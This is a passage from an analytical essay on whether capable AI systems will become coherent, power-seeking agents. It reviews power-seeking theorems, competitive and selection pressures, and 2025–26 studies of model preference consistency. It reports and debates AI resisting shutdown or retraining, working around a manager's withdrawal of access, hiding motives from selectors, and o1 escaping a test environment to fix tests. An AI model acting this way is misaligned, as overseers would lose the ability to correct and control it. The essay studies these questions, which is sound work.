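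This is a good argument that a planner can be dangerous without caring about anything. But the time machine is a poor guide to how dangerous most planners are, because it is a more perfect maximizer than any AI could be. As with the satisficer that ran a factory, the danger depends largely on where the search starts and what it rules out. So the claim that planning is enough to make an AI dangerous holds for a planner that searches widely and scores plans on little besides the task.

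#### Do the laws apply to every engine?

Yudkowsky expected replies like this and explained why they frustrated him. His best way of teaching people why a capable AI would resist correction was to have them try to design one that wouldn't, and to show them how each attempt failed. These exercises require people to work within expected-utility theory, but people then say that they will simply build an agent without explicit expected utilities.

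He thought they resembled inventors of perpetual motion machines who think thermodynamics applies only to the idealized engine in the textbook. He argued that people are not clean planners either, but achieve things only insofar as the parts of their minds together work roughly like one. A person can find food in very different environments, so something in them must be searching, in effect, for movements that end in a meal.

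Physicists can derive a limit on the efficiency of every heat engine, however it is built, from the same laws that describe an ideal one. No comparable theorem states that every system that gets a lot done must resist correction. The coherence theorems don't imply this, because a coherent agent can value almost anything, including its operators' consent. Yudkowsky may be right that successful people approximate planners, but people who can find food in every environment are also usually restrained enough not to steal it.

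Ngo made a similar point about obedience. He suggested that an AI trained on a lot of data that rewarded obedience might learn it as a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes override that instinct, but he thought a constraint that strong would be a good start. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximize genetic fitness, which hardly exists. He also pointed out that it would take a huge number of rules to work as well as a goal, because the world is complicated and a planner can adapt to it by itself. Ngo agreed that rules can't replace goals. He claimed only that "do as you are told" might be as natural a goal for a mind as making paperclips.

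Jaan Tallinn, who was reading along, added that people prefer others to follow rules because it makes them easier to trust, and willingly accept some loss of competence in return. If AI developers accepted the same tradeoff, an AI could plan well while following rules that limit which plans it can make.

#### An argument without maximizers

In 2022 the LessWrong contributor DragonGod questioned the emphasis on expected-utility maximizers. DragonGod did not expect the AI systems that matter to be maximizers, and thought arguments that rest on them were mostly disconnected from reality. Shard theory and Wentworth's committees of subagents were among the reasons. DragonGod still regarded AI as a threat to humanity's existence and planned to work on AI safety.

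The reasons for concern had little to do with the axioms of expected utility. Power helps a system pursue its goals even if it has no simple utility function, just as it helps people. Power-seeking systems may also spread at the expense of other systems because they are more useful to businesses, some humans want power, and such systems promote themselves. DragonGod thought people would lose control of the future before they died out, if they died out at all.

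The replies showed why the maximizer had lasted so long as a model. One commenter said researchers have no good mathematics for goal-directed systems that don't maximize, so they reason about the case they can handle. Another warned that agents in a wider class have fewer properties in common, which makes it harder to prove that any of them is safe. A third thought the important question was where a system gets its abilities. A language model that learns by imitating people can be very capable without choosing its actions by their consequences, but this commenter doubted that imitation alone could take an AI far beyond the best humans.

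DragonGod's list is a better argument for worrying about AI than for any particular classic reply. Most of it is about which systems would succeed in a competitive world, and none of it covers what a given AI would do if someone tried to turn it off.

### What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proved a mathematical version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. Turner later regretted the work.

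A small case illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or stay on and settle in the kitchen, the garden or the workshop, and nobody knows how it values these four endings. Any four different values can be assigned to the endings in 24 ways. Being off has the highest value in 6 of them. In the other 18, one of the three places has the highest value, so a robot that chooses the best ending stays on.

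Turner and colleagues defined the power of a situation as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in situation *s*, *V**(*s*) is the total reward from the best course of action starting there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current situation, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the values of the robot's four endings are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2. Staying on has a power of 3/4, the average value of the largest of three such numbers.

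Turner and colleagues proved a general theorem about pairs of situations in which the futures open to an agent in the first include a relabelled copy of those open to it in the second. At least as many rearrangements of the agent's goals give it more power in the first situation as give it more power in the second. They also proved that the best course of action tends to lead toward the larger set of futures. Being shut down usually leaves only one future, so for most goals it is best to avoid shutdown. They conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

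#### Agents that don't find the best option

The 2021 theorems applied only to agents that always take the best course of action, and such agents are maximizers. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed this limitation in 2022. They studied "retargetable" decision-makers, which can be redirected from one set of outcomes to another by changing their settings. In the robot's case, the settings are the values of the endings. If every setting that makes the robot switch off has three rearranged versions of its own that make it stay on, then the robot stays on under at least three quarters of all settings.

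This applies to a robot that is content with either of its two favourite endings and tosses a coin between them. Averaged over the 24 assignments, it still stays on three times out of four. But so does a robot that always picks the ending it values *least*. Nobody would say the second robot wants power. It usually stays on because three of the four endings require staying on.

The 2022 result therefore answers the objection that only maximizers avoid shutdown, but we learn less from it about motives. It also applies only to retargetable systems, and designers could try to build one that isn't. A robot that switches off whenever someone asks, whatever value it puts on the kitchen, is not retargetable in this way, because rearranging its values doesn't change what it does. The theorem doesn't establish whether training can produce such a robot.

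### Would an AI pursue power at any cost?

Philosophers have attacked the next step, from the usefulness of power to a forecast of what AI will do. In June 2026, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separated three claims that writers on AI risk tend to run together:

- Some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve almost any goal.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
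- They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from the first claim to the second in a single sentence. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Thorstad could use money for many things but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, out of concern for other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The third claim is much stronger than the second. Most people want a salary, few are willing to rob banks, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

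An AI with slightly wrong goals isn't necessarily dangerous. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would have a wrong goal but harm nobody. Thorstad says the argument for danger needs an AI that puts far too little weight on human disempowerment, or one whose other goals can grow valuable enough to outweigh it.

The staple-making AI shows when the second of these would happen. Suppose it has 1,000 units of its own, could seize a million by taking control from people, and counts doing so as a loss of 10 points. Because each extra staple is worth less to it than the last, the seizure would gain it only about 7 points, so it would leave people alone. If every staple were worth a fixed 0.05 points, the seizure would gain it about 50,000. With diminishing value, the AI would still seize control if it could gain about 20 million units.

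#### Can theorems or examples close the gap?

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't supply the missing step. They are mainly about avoiding shutdown. An AI's ability to avoid shutdown matters once it has decided to do something terrible, but the theorems don't show that it will decide to. "Power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, so even an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in this sense.

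Thorstad objects by adding some harmless places to the map. Suppose engineers replace the robot's single "off" state with ten dreams in which it counts sheep, and the robot can move freely among the dreams but never leave them. Ten of the 13 endings are now dreams, so by the same counting as before, the robot prefers a dream under 10 of 13 assignments. This implies that engineers could make the robot safe by telling it about the dreams. If that seems absurd, because any sensible agent would see that the dreams are all much alike, then counting endings was never a good way to predict what an agent will value.

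Defenders can correctly answer that money and computers help with most projects and dreams don't, but this is Omohundro's informal argument again, and the counting adds little to it. Thorstad illustrates the same weakness with another example. Someone who would help an old lady across the street could in theory have had the opposite values and robbed her, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Neither fact makes it likely that a person raised in the usual way would become a robber. That likelihood depends on how the person, or the AI, came to have its values, which the theorems don't model. Belrose and Pope made the same complaint about counting arguments for scheming.

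The philosopher Dmitri Gallow similarly argues from decision theory that nobody can show that AI will seek power in a harmful way without assuming more about its goals. Thorstad reports Gallow's finding that superintelligent agents may well favour choices that keep their options open. But disempowering humanity might close options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. A tendency to keep options open also doesn't imply that the agent would make them as secure as possible by removing every conceivable threat.

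#### How much do these objections settle?

Thorstad's positive reasons for expecting decent values are weaker. One is a conversation in which Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused and explained why this would be wrong. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had used that plan to illustrate a badly specified goal, so the answer shows that a modern model understands more than the literal instruction. It doesn't show what a model would do if it had the power, and an AI that understood people without caring about them could give the same answer.

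Thorstad also asks the defenders to prove more than they need to. The third claim concerns "a wide range" of intelligent agents, but Carlsmith, in a version of the argument that Thorstad quotes, claims only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people. If companies build thousands of different systems, the exceptions may matter more than the typical system.

Amodei himself takes roughly this view. He rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power, but accepts the more modest claim that AI models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. An AI might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, decide that humans deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game where it must defeat everyone else. It might also seek power because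 it has a power-hungry personality. None of these cases involves a maximizer, and in most of them the AI doesn't want power as a means to anything.

Zvi considered this version far too mild, but it is the easiest to defend, because it makes no claim about how every capable AI must behave. It is also harder to use, because someone who knows only that an AI might behave strangely can predict very little and has to test it. If they knew that the AI wanted only paperclips, they could predict that it would resist being switched off.

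### What is left for a planner?

If an AI plans without maximizing, the replies about unlimited effort on a limited task and about seizing the reward fail. The other replies still hold, at least in a weaker form.

The surviving replies all describe something the AI could do or would have a reason to do. To conclude that humans will go extinct, each defender needs another premise. Yudkowsky adds that the AI will not value people, and Zvi adds that a sufficiently advanced AI will shed whatever keeps it from acting optimally. These are claims about what training produces and how an AI changes as it becomes more capable, and neither follows from its ability to plan.

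## Will competition push AI systems toward coherent agency?

An AI's ability to plan doesn't imply that it will disregard people or lose its scruples, so the defenders need another reason to expect this. They most often cite competition. Companies and governments want AI systems that get more done than their rivals' systems, and the defenders expect the most effective systems to be coherent agents. Turner rejects the classic model of a maximizing AI, but he also worries about competitive pressure.

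Four separate arguments support this expectation. They concern what buyers pay for, what long tasks require, which systems spread, and how far an AI can get by imitating people.

All four depend on what "coherent" means. A barrister may argue hard for a landlord on Monday and just as hard for a tenant on Tuesday. The barrister is coherent within each case, but no single view about rents explains both arguments. Customers clearly pay for AI that is coherent within a task, but the strongest classic replies apply only to an AI that is coherent across tasks. An AI has no reason to hide its aims for months, or to gather resources for later, unless it wants something that outlasts its current task.

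### Buyers pay for systems that act

In 2012, some of Karnofsky's readers predicted that people would turn tools into agents. Gwern made the fullest case for this in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

Part of the case is that as AI gets faster, a company loses more speed by keeping a person in the loop. Suppose a trading program takes half a second to find a trade, and a person takes another half second to approve it. Removing the person would double the firm's speed. If engineers then make the program ten times as fast, it needs only 0.05 seconds, but the person still needs 0.5, so removing the person would make the firm 11 times as fast.

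People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern reports that by about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square.

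Gwern also argued that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. Suppose a system has to find, to the nearest degree, a material's melting point between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it learns only from tests at random temperatures, it may need about a thousand tests. If it can choose each temperature, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range each time, which takes ten tests. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat would also learn faster if it could ask for more cats. And an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

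The argument's weak point is how broadly it uses the word "agent". A system that chooses which temperature to test next is acting, but it needs no aim beyond finding the melting point. A commenter who works in the trading industry pointed out that even trading programs, among the most autonomous AI systems in use, can take only a narrow range of actions. Gwern was right that companies would sell agents, but the essay doesn't show that those agents will have goals of their own. Gwern also concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop their adoption.

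#### How much agency would they buy?

Grace asked how far the market would push AI systems along the spectrum from thermostat to maximizer. A goal-directed system is valuable because a customer can give it an objective and let it work out what to do. A maximizer would be best at this if the customer could state the objective perfectly. But if small errors in a maximizer's goal lead to terrible results, they should also lead to many smaller unpleasant surprises, which customers also dislike. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways. Grace therefore thought the market might favour pseudo-agents, which push toward a goal without taking every opportunity to reach it.

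This argument is weaker when the surprises happen to other people. Suppose a sales agent that bends the rules earns its company an extra $10 million a year, costs the company $2 million in complaints, and does $15 million of damage to others. The company gains $8 million, but society as a whole loses $7 million. Grace accepted that buyers would probably choose more agency than is best for society, but saw no reason to expect a very high degree of it.

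Grace also described a possible future in which most customers want systems like the early GPT models, which turn one piece of text into another. Demand for agents has made that picture outdated. But customers have even more reason to want predictability from an agent than from a text model, because an agent can do more damage.

### Could many small services do the same work?

Drexler proposed that AI could become superintelligent as a collection of services, each with a bounded job. Some services would develop new ones, and agents would be one kind of product among many. An engineering firm, for example, might use one service to turn a client's wishes into a specification, another to generate designs, and others to simulate and score them. The client would then choose from the best designs.

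In a system like this, competition would work against components that pursue goals beyond their tasks. A component that spends computing power on anything except its task costs more to run, so developers have a reason to replace it. Human involvement also has commercial value, because the firm has to find out what the client wants.

Drexler agreed with Gwern about speed, but only for decisions that have to be quick. He expected people to hand over missile guidance and financial trading to AI, but thought leaders would keep control of strategy, where there is more time and mistakes are more serious. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy provides for a very fast response. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options to leaders.

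Several writers doubted that the work would stay divided among separate services. Thinking Complete's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, objected that many tasks don't split neatly into subtasks, and that agents trained for broad work would not stay within bounds. Soares told Drexler that the services would either be too weak to matter or include one general enough to bring back the whole alignment problem.

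Bayesian Investor's *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) described why a buyer might be tempted by agent-like AI. A company manager can set a budget for each department, while someone who wants a larger business empire invests in many companies and rewards those that promise the most profit, without trying to predict how much each will spend on research. Treating AI systems like those companies would break the limits that Drexler wanted. Another reader pointed out that bounded services may be enough for an economy that makes things, but that a person who wants more money would pay a lot for an AI that could earn it unsupervised.

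*Tools want to become agents* describes a related problem with asking an AI only for advice. The AI is itself one of its owner's most powerful resources, so the best plan for reaching a goal may be to let the AI carry it out.

Drexler's forecast has done better than these objections might suggest. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his general picture still fit reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he hadn't expected. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credited him with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services rather than as one inscrutable agent. But a service with a narrow job can still run on a general model that also runs thousands of other services. If training gives that model an unwanted motive, the motive could affect all of them, and dividing up the jobs would not remove it.

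### Does finishing a long task require wanting something?

By 2023 some people were asking those who had predicted dangerous agents when they would change their minds, since language models didn't seem to want anything. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, Soares (2023) answered that the models were also bad at long projects, and that these were nearly the same fact.

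A long project keeps running into unforeseen problems, and a system will finish it only if it keeps returning to its target after each one. Soares counts this as wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about feelings. People don't usually say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it threw out some oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

Soares added that the target might not be the one its trainers intended. If developers build a system that is very good at getting past obstacles and then discover it has the wrong target, their attempt to shut it down will be another obstacle for it to get past.

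Models have since become much better at long projects. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026), the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Computing capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's "Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year..." (November 2026).

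*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that developers are deliberately training AI systems toward agency because customers want agents. It also predicts that models will become more driven as they train on harder problems, and cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to repair some broken tests.

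*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) looked for simple abilities that might underlie long tasks, such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on a simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, which measures how well AI systems fix real software problems. This fits Soares's view that recovering from setbacks is a large part of long work. But better models tend to score higher on most tests, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes success on SWE-bench. A system can also be adaptable without having a lasting goal.

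#### Two senses of wanting

Critics replied that Soares was using "wanting" in a sense too weak for his conclusion. An agent told to raise a shop's sales will work around problems to do so. If its user tells it the next morning to run down the stock, it will do that just as persistently. People can therefore change what such a system wants by changing its instructions. The arguments about AI risk depend on systems having goals that people can't change or test so easily.

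Soares had argued elsewhere that people can't avoid the problem by asking for a complete plan in advance. Even in chess, nobody can write down a reply to every possible sequence of moves. A biologist's next experiment depends on making sense of the last one, so a useful plan for research has to include something that keeps thinking as results come in.

His critics answered that people could ask the AI for one step at a time. Suppose a project takes six months, and a reviewer rates each hour of the AI's work by how much it seems to help the project. Training on those ratings rewards work that looks sensible to the reviewer, whether or not the project succeeds. The AI could then finish the project while aiming only to do each hour's work well. It might be less effective than an AI trained on final results, but training on final results would be very slow because each one takes six months.

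Training on results can be dangerous even if it doesn't produce a lasting goal. Suppose an agent has to move a company's records to a new system by Friday, but a file is missing, a server is slow, and then a manager withdraws its access. A good agent works around the file and server problems but stops when the manager intervenes. If its training rewarded only completed moves, the agent will have learned to treat the manager's decision as another fault to work around. This modest version of the off-switch reply assumes only that the agent is coherent within a task.

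In a review of Soares's post, Byrnes accepted that doing long tasks is linked to wanting things, but denied that this meant disaster. An AI might want to finish a project and also want to act with integrity, with the second desire strong enough to prevail when the two conflict. Developers might design the drive to finish so that it never makes betraying people look attractive. Or people could stay involved in long projects rather than build AI that does them alone, although economic pressures work against that.

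### Which systems would spread?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies natural selection to the whole population of AI systems. It uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. It argues that AI systems meet all three because developers build many kinds, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

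One of his examples is a company that tells its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI can do everything the law-abiding one can and has some extra options. The rival will tend to earn more, so other companies will copy it. Systems that persuade people to give them more freedom, or become so useful that nobody dares to switch them off, should spread for the same reason.

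Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) complained that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions from a verbal argument and should have built a model. Hendrycks does refer to the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait. If copies are exact, the equation reduces to

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*

where *z* is an individual's trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and *w̄* is the average number of copies.

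Suppose that half of all AI systems are lax about the law (*z* = 1) and half are strict (*z* = 0). In each generation a strict system leaves 1 copy and a lax one leaves 1.05. The covariance between *z* and the number of copies is 0.0125 and the average number of copies is 1.025, so the share of lax systems rises from 50% to 51.2%. After 50 generations it is 92%.

If regulators find and withdraw a tenth of the lax systems' copies in every generation, a lax system leaves only 0.945 copies, and after 50 generations fewer than 6% of systems are lax. A fairly small change in enforcement reverses the outcome, so Hendrycks has to show that breaking rules would still give AI systems an advantage after customers, courts and regulators had responded.

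#### Wolves or dogs?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich dispute this step. They argue that blind natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but that when people do the selecting, they get the traits they choose. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but most are friendly because breeders didn't let aggressive ones breed. Boudry and Friederich think AI is in a similar position, because developers, customers and regulators decide which systems to copy and mostly want obedient ones.

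They add that fierce competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and one that neglects it can lose its customers. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics had expected competition to erode its standards. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a shorter version for general readers, extends the argument to military rivals, since no country wants a weapon that might turn on its makers.

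The comparison with airlines leaves out people harmed by a product they never chose. Passengers die when their plane crashes, so they have a strong reason to choose a careful airline. But the company in the sales example profits from its rule-bending agent while other people suffer the damage. Customers may also choose badly for themselves. Drexler warned that if developers compete on how popular their systems' advice is, appealing but harmful advice may win, much as false news stories often attract the most attention.

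Breeders also have to notice a bad trait before they can remove it. A dog that bites is easy to identify, but an AI might understand how people are selecting it and hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a selfish motive to hide must already be selfish, so the hiding can't explain how selection made it selfish. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but a weaker one to people who think training could produce the selfish motive in some other way.

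Both sides agree that if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, blind selection could produce the traits that Hendrycks fears.

Even Hendrycks's worst case does not require a maximizer. He cites the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke has no plan and no utility function. A population of AI systems could likewise take power from people without any of them pursuing a single goal. This is a reason to worry about AI, but it doesn't support the classic prediction that each capable AI will guard its own goal.

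### How far can imitation take an AI?

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), thinks the most capable AI will have to choose its plans by their consequences, whichever kind of AI reaches the market first. Byrnes argues that an AI couldn't found a company and run it for years, or invent a new field of science, by acting at random, so there must be some explanation of how it finds the right actions.

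Byrnes sees only two explanations for an AI's abilities that work in practice. The AI might imitate what skilled people would do, or it might search for actions that lead to its target outcome. He believes that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and that they are not ruthless because the people they imitate mostly aren't. He expects systems that search for the best outcome to be ruthless unless programmers find a way to prevent it, and he says nobody knows how. For example, a system that starts with a rule against lying would end up avoiding only the lies that people might detect.

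Byrnes therefore expects one of two outcomes. If language models continue to depend on imitation, they will never go far beyond what people already know, and someone will eventually replace them with a different kind of AI that can. Otherwise, developers will get language models to go that far, which would require making them choose plans by their consequences. He expects this because AI capable of creating entire new industries would be worth a fortune.

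Byrnes illustrates the limit of imitation with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a comparable position went from the Stone Age to modern science. The models would also come up with new ideas, but they would need a way to select which ones to keep, or errors would pile up. He argues that this filter has to depend on what works. Over the centuries, the filter would matter more, and what the models had learned from human writing would matter less.

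One commenter objected that people also plan by considering consequences, so an AI that imitated them well enough would copy their ability to invent things along with their scruples. The commenter also suggested that intelligent adults who could remember only the past hour might still make great progress by keeping good notes, so perhaps models with external memory could too. Byrnes replied that today's models can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but have not learned the process that changed the person.

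Events since February have made the first half of the dilemma harder to defend. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding", October 2026). Models can evidently produce important results that no human had written down, at least in subjects where a computer can check the answer.

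Byrnes could reply that training on correct answers has already begun to make the models plan by consequences. But the other half of the dilemma then depends on his claim that such planning makes a mind ruthless by default. Humans are his own example of minds that made open-ended progress this way, and he credits social instincts with keeping them from being ruthless. Nobody knows whether values that a model picks up from human writing could prevent ruthlessness too, or how much further training those values would survive.

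### Does one coherent task lead to one lasting goal?

Buyers have a good reason not to want an AI with lasting goals of its own. The same model may plan deliveries for two rival supermarkets on the same day, and having its own long-term plans for the grocery trade would make it less useful to both. Developers would try to remove any such goal they noticed, so the goals that survive competition should mostly be ones that nobody notices.

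The difference between the two kinds of coherence shrinks as tasks become broader. Hendrycks describes how this could happen in a marketing department. At first, people write detailed instructions for every advertisement and check the results. After a year without problems, they ask only for a new campaign based on past successes. Later they give the AI a bank account, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire. If a company told one AI to raise its profits over the next ten years, that task would cover nearly everything the AI did. The AI would then have a reason to stay switched on, gather resources, and stop its owners from changing their minds, even if it had no goal beyond the task.

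Companies don't have to delegate in this way. A board could ask for a new plan every quarter, as many boards do with human managers, and keep the power to reject it. Drexler and Grace give reasons to expect this, especially if earlier systems have caused expensive surprises. Gwern's argument about speed is a reason to doubt it wherever a rival would win by moving first.

Training one model on many tasks might also give it a lasting goal based on what the tasks have in common, but that goal could be obedience rather than the reward-seeking that Turner came to worry about. An AI might also remove conflicts between its goals, as Grace and Dai suggested, and end up with a consistent goal of doing as it is told.

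Grace pointed out that every such pressure has limited strength, and that a disaster would require a certain amount of goal-directedness. Showing that a pressure exists doesn't show that it is strong enough, or acts quickly enough, to produce that amount.

#### Would a slower race help?

People can regulate competition, and several proposals for doing so appeared in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

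A delay alone would do little to weaken the defenders' argument, because companies would still want agents when it ended. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days ("Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'", December 2026).

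Compulsory testing and the power to block training could matter more. Like the regulators in the example of lax and strict systems, they would make it less profitable to build an AI that evades its limits. But this would work only if the tests could detect that kind of AI and both measures applied to all the developers who might otherwise gain by building it.

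## How coherent are the AI systems of 2025 and 2026?

Grace expected pressure from several sides to make AI systems more coherent, but did not claim to know how strong it would be. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure how coherent existing models are. Some test whether a model ranks outcomes consistently. Others test whether it makes the same mistake each time, whether it puts all its ability into a task, or what it does when it works alone. A model can be coherent in one of these ways but not in others, just as an office worker might always rank holidays in the same order but make different mistakes every day and put in half the effort they could.

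### Do models rank outcomes consistently?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether utility functions could describe the choices of language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, since this can affect the answer.

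They then fitted scores to each model's choices. Every outcome has an average score μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model chooses outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*)/√(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If a parrot's average score is 1 point higher than a kayak's, and each score has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. If the scores also predict choices that played no part in fitting them, the model has something like a stable ranking.

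The scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles of the kind that cost the metal trader its money. A model that tossed a coin for every pair would have a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models had cycles in fewer than 1% of them.

Some of the tests involved gambles, which most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are about. Mazeika and colleagues compared the value a model put on a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, with the average value of its possible results, and found that the two were closer in more capable models. Larger models also valued some situations for what they were likely to lead to, but the effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their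 highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

These results favour the defenders, who expected preferences to become more consistent as systems became more capable. They are weaker evidence about whether the preferences are dangerous. The more capable models mostly disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, so greater consistency did not bring a desire for power by any means. But larger models were more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. This fits Omohundro's prediction that AI systems would try to keep their goals, although, as Mazeika and colleagues pointed out, disliking such futures in a questionnaire is not the same as actively resisting retraining.

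#### Changing the question

On questions about human lives, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this was partly because the question format forced the model to favour one side. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on a scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some nationalities. When they added a neutral answer, it chose that every time.

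This result shows that a forced choice can produce a ranking that doesn't appear in GPT-4o's answers when the model has another option. It doesn't show that GPT-4o has inconsistent values, because valuing all lives equally is coherent. The ranking could still matter if a hospital used the model to decide which of two patients to treat first, since the model would then have to choose.

Forced choices also can't detect incomplete preferences. Mazeika and colleagues took larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences, but someone who can't rank pistachio against mint will still name a flavour if made to choose. Even a neutral answer could mean indifference or a preferential gap. To find out which, researchers could add one life to one side and see whether the model still had no preference, which would suggest a gap.

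Other changes of wording should not matter to an agent with stable values. Khan and colleagues gave five models questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. This often shifted the models' answers by more than a standard deviation of the differences between countries. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) reports a larger effect for questions about how much money would make up for an inconvenience to the user. Asking in a language other than English nearly always raised the amount, in some cases about a hundredfold.

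A utility function could assign a separate value to the same delay in each language. But this would repeat Shah's recipe, and the function would not help anyone predict the model's answer in a language they had not tried.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked two kinds of question about the prices that person would accept for flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $200 for one hotel and $260 for another. If both cost $150, the model should judge that the traveller would prefer the second until its price rose by $60. The models' answers to the two kinds of question differed so much that no single utility function could account for both. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the result is evidence about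 their judgment more than about their own aims.

#### When the model has to do what it chose

A model's choice between imaginary outcomes has no consequences for it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to start work on whatever they chose. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions, mostly from the website Quora, and had to answer the question it picked from each pair. More capable models had fewer preference cycles, and the correlation between a model's capability and its chance of having a cycle was −0.67.

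Some models often picked an option because of its position, which produces cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out the models that did this most, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 in a similar experiment with professional tasks. The second figure could easily be chance. They preferred the results for all 20 models, because a model that chooses by position is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable, but a model that stops choosing by position may have become better at comparing the options without becoming more goal-directed.

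The preferences they found were not ones a company would obviously want. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They preferred abstract questions to nearly everything real users had asked, and these questions were similar to what the models wrote about when free to choose any subject. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

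This supports the classic argument that training can produce preferences its designers did not intend. It is weak evidence that those preferences will be dangerous, since a dislike of alphabetical lists gives a model little reason to seize control. Wang and colleagues could not test the versions of the models from before fine-tuning, so they don't know which stage of training produced the preferences.

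#### Do models work for what they prefer?

If a model pursued some outcome the way the pi machine pursued digits, it should work harder when its work could bring that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted scores to each model's choices among policies and among lives saved in various groups. On average, the scores predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

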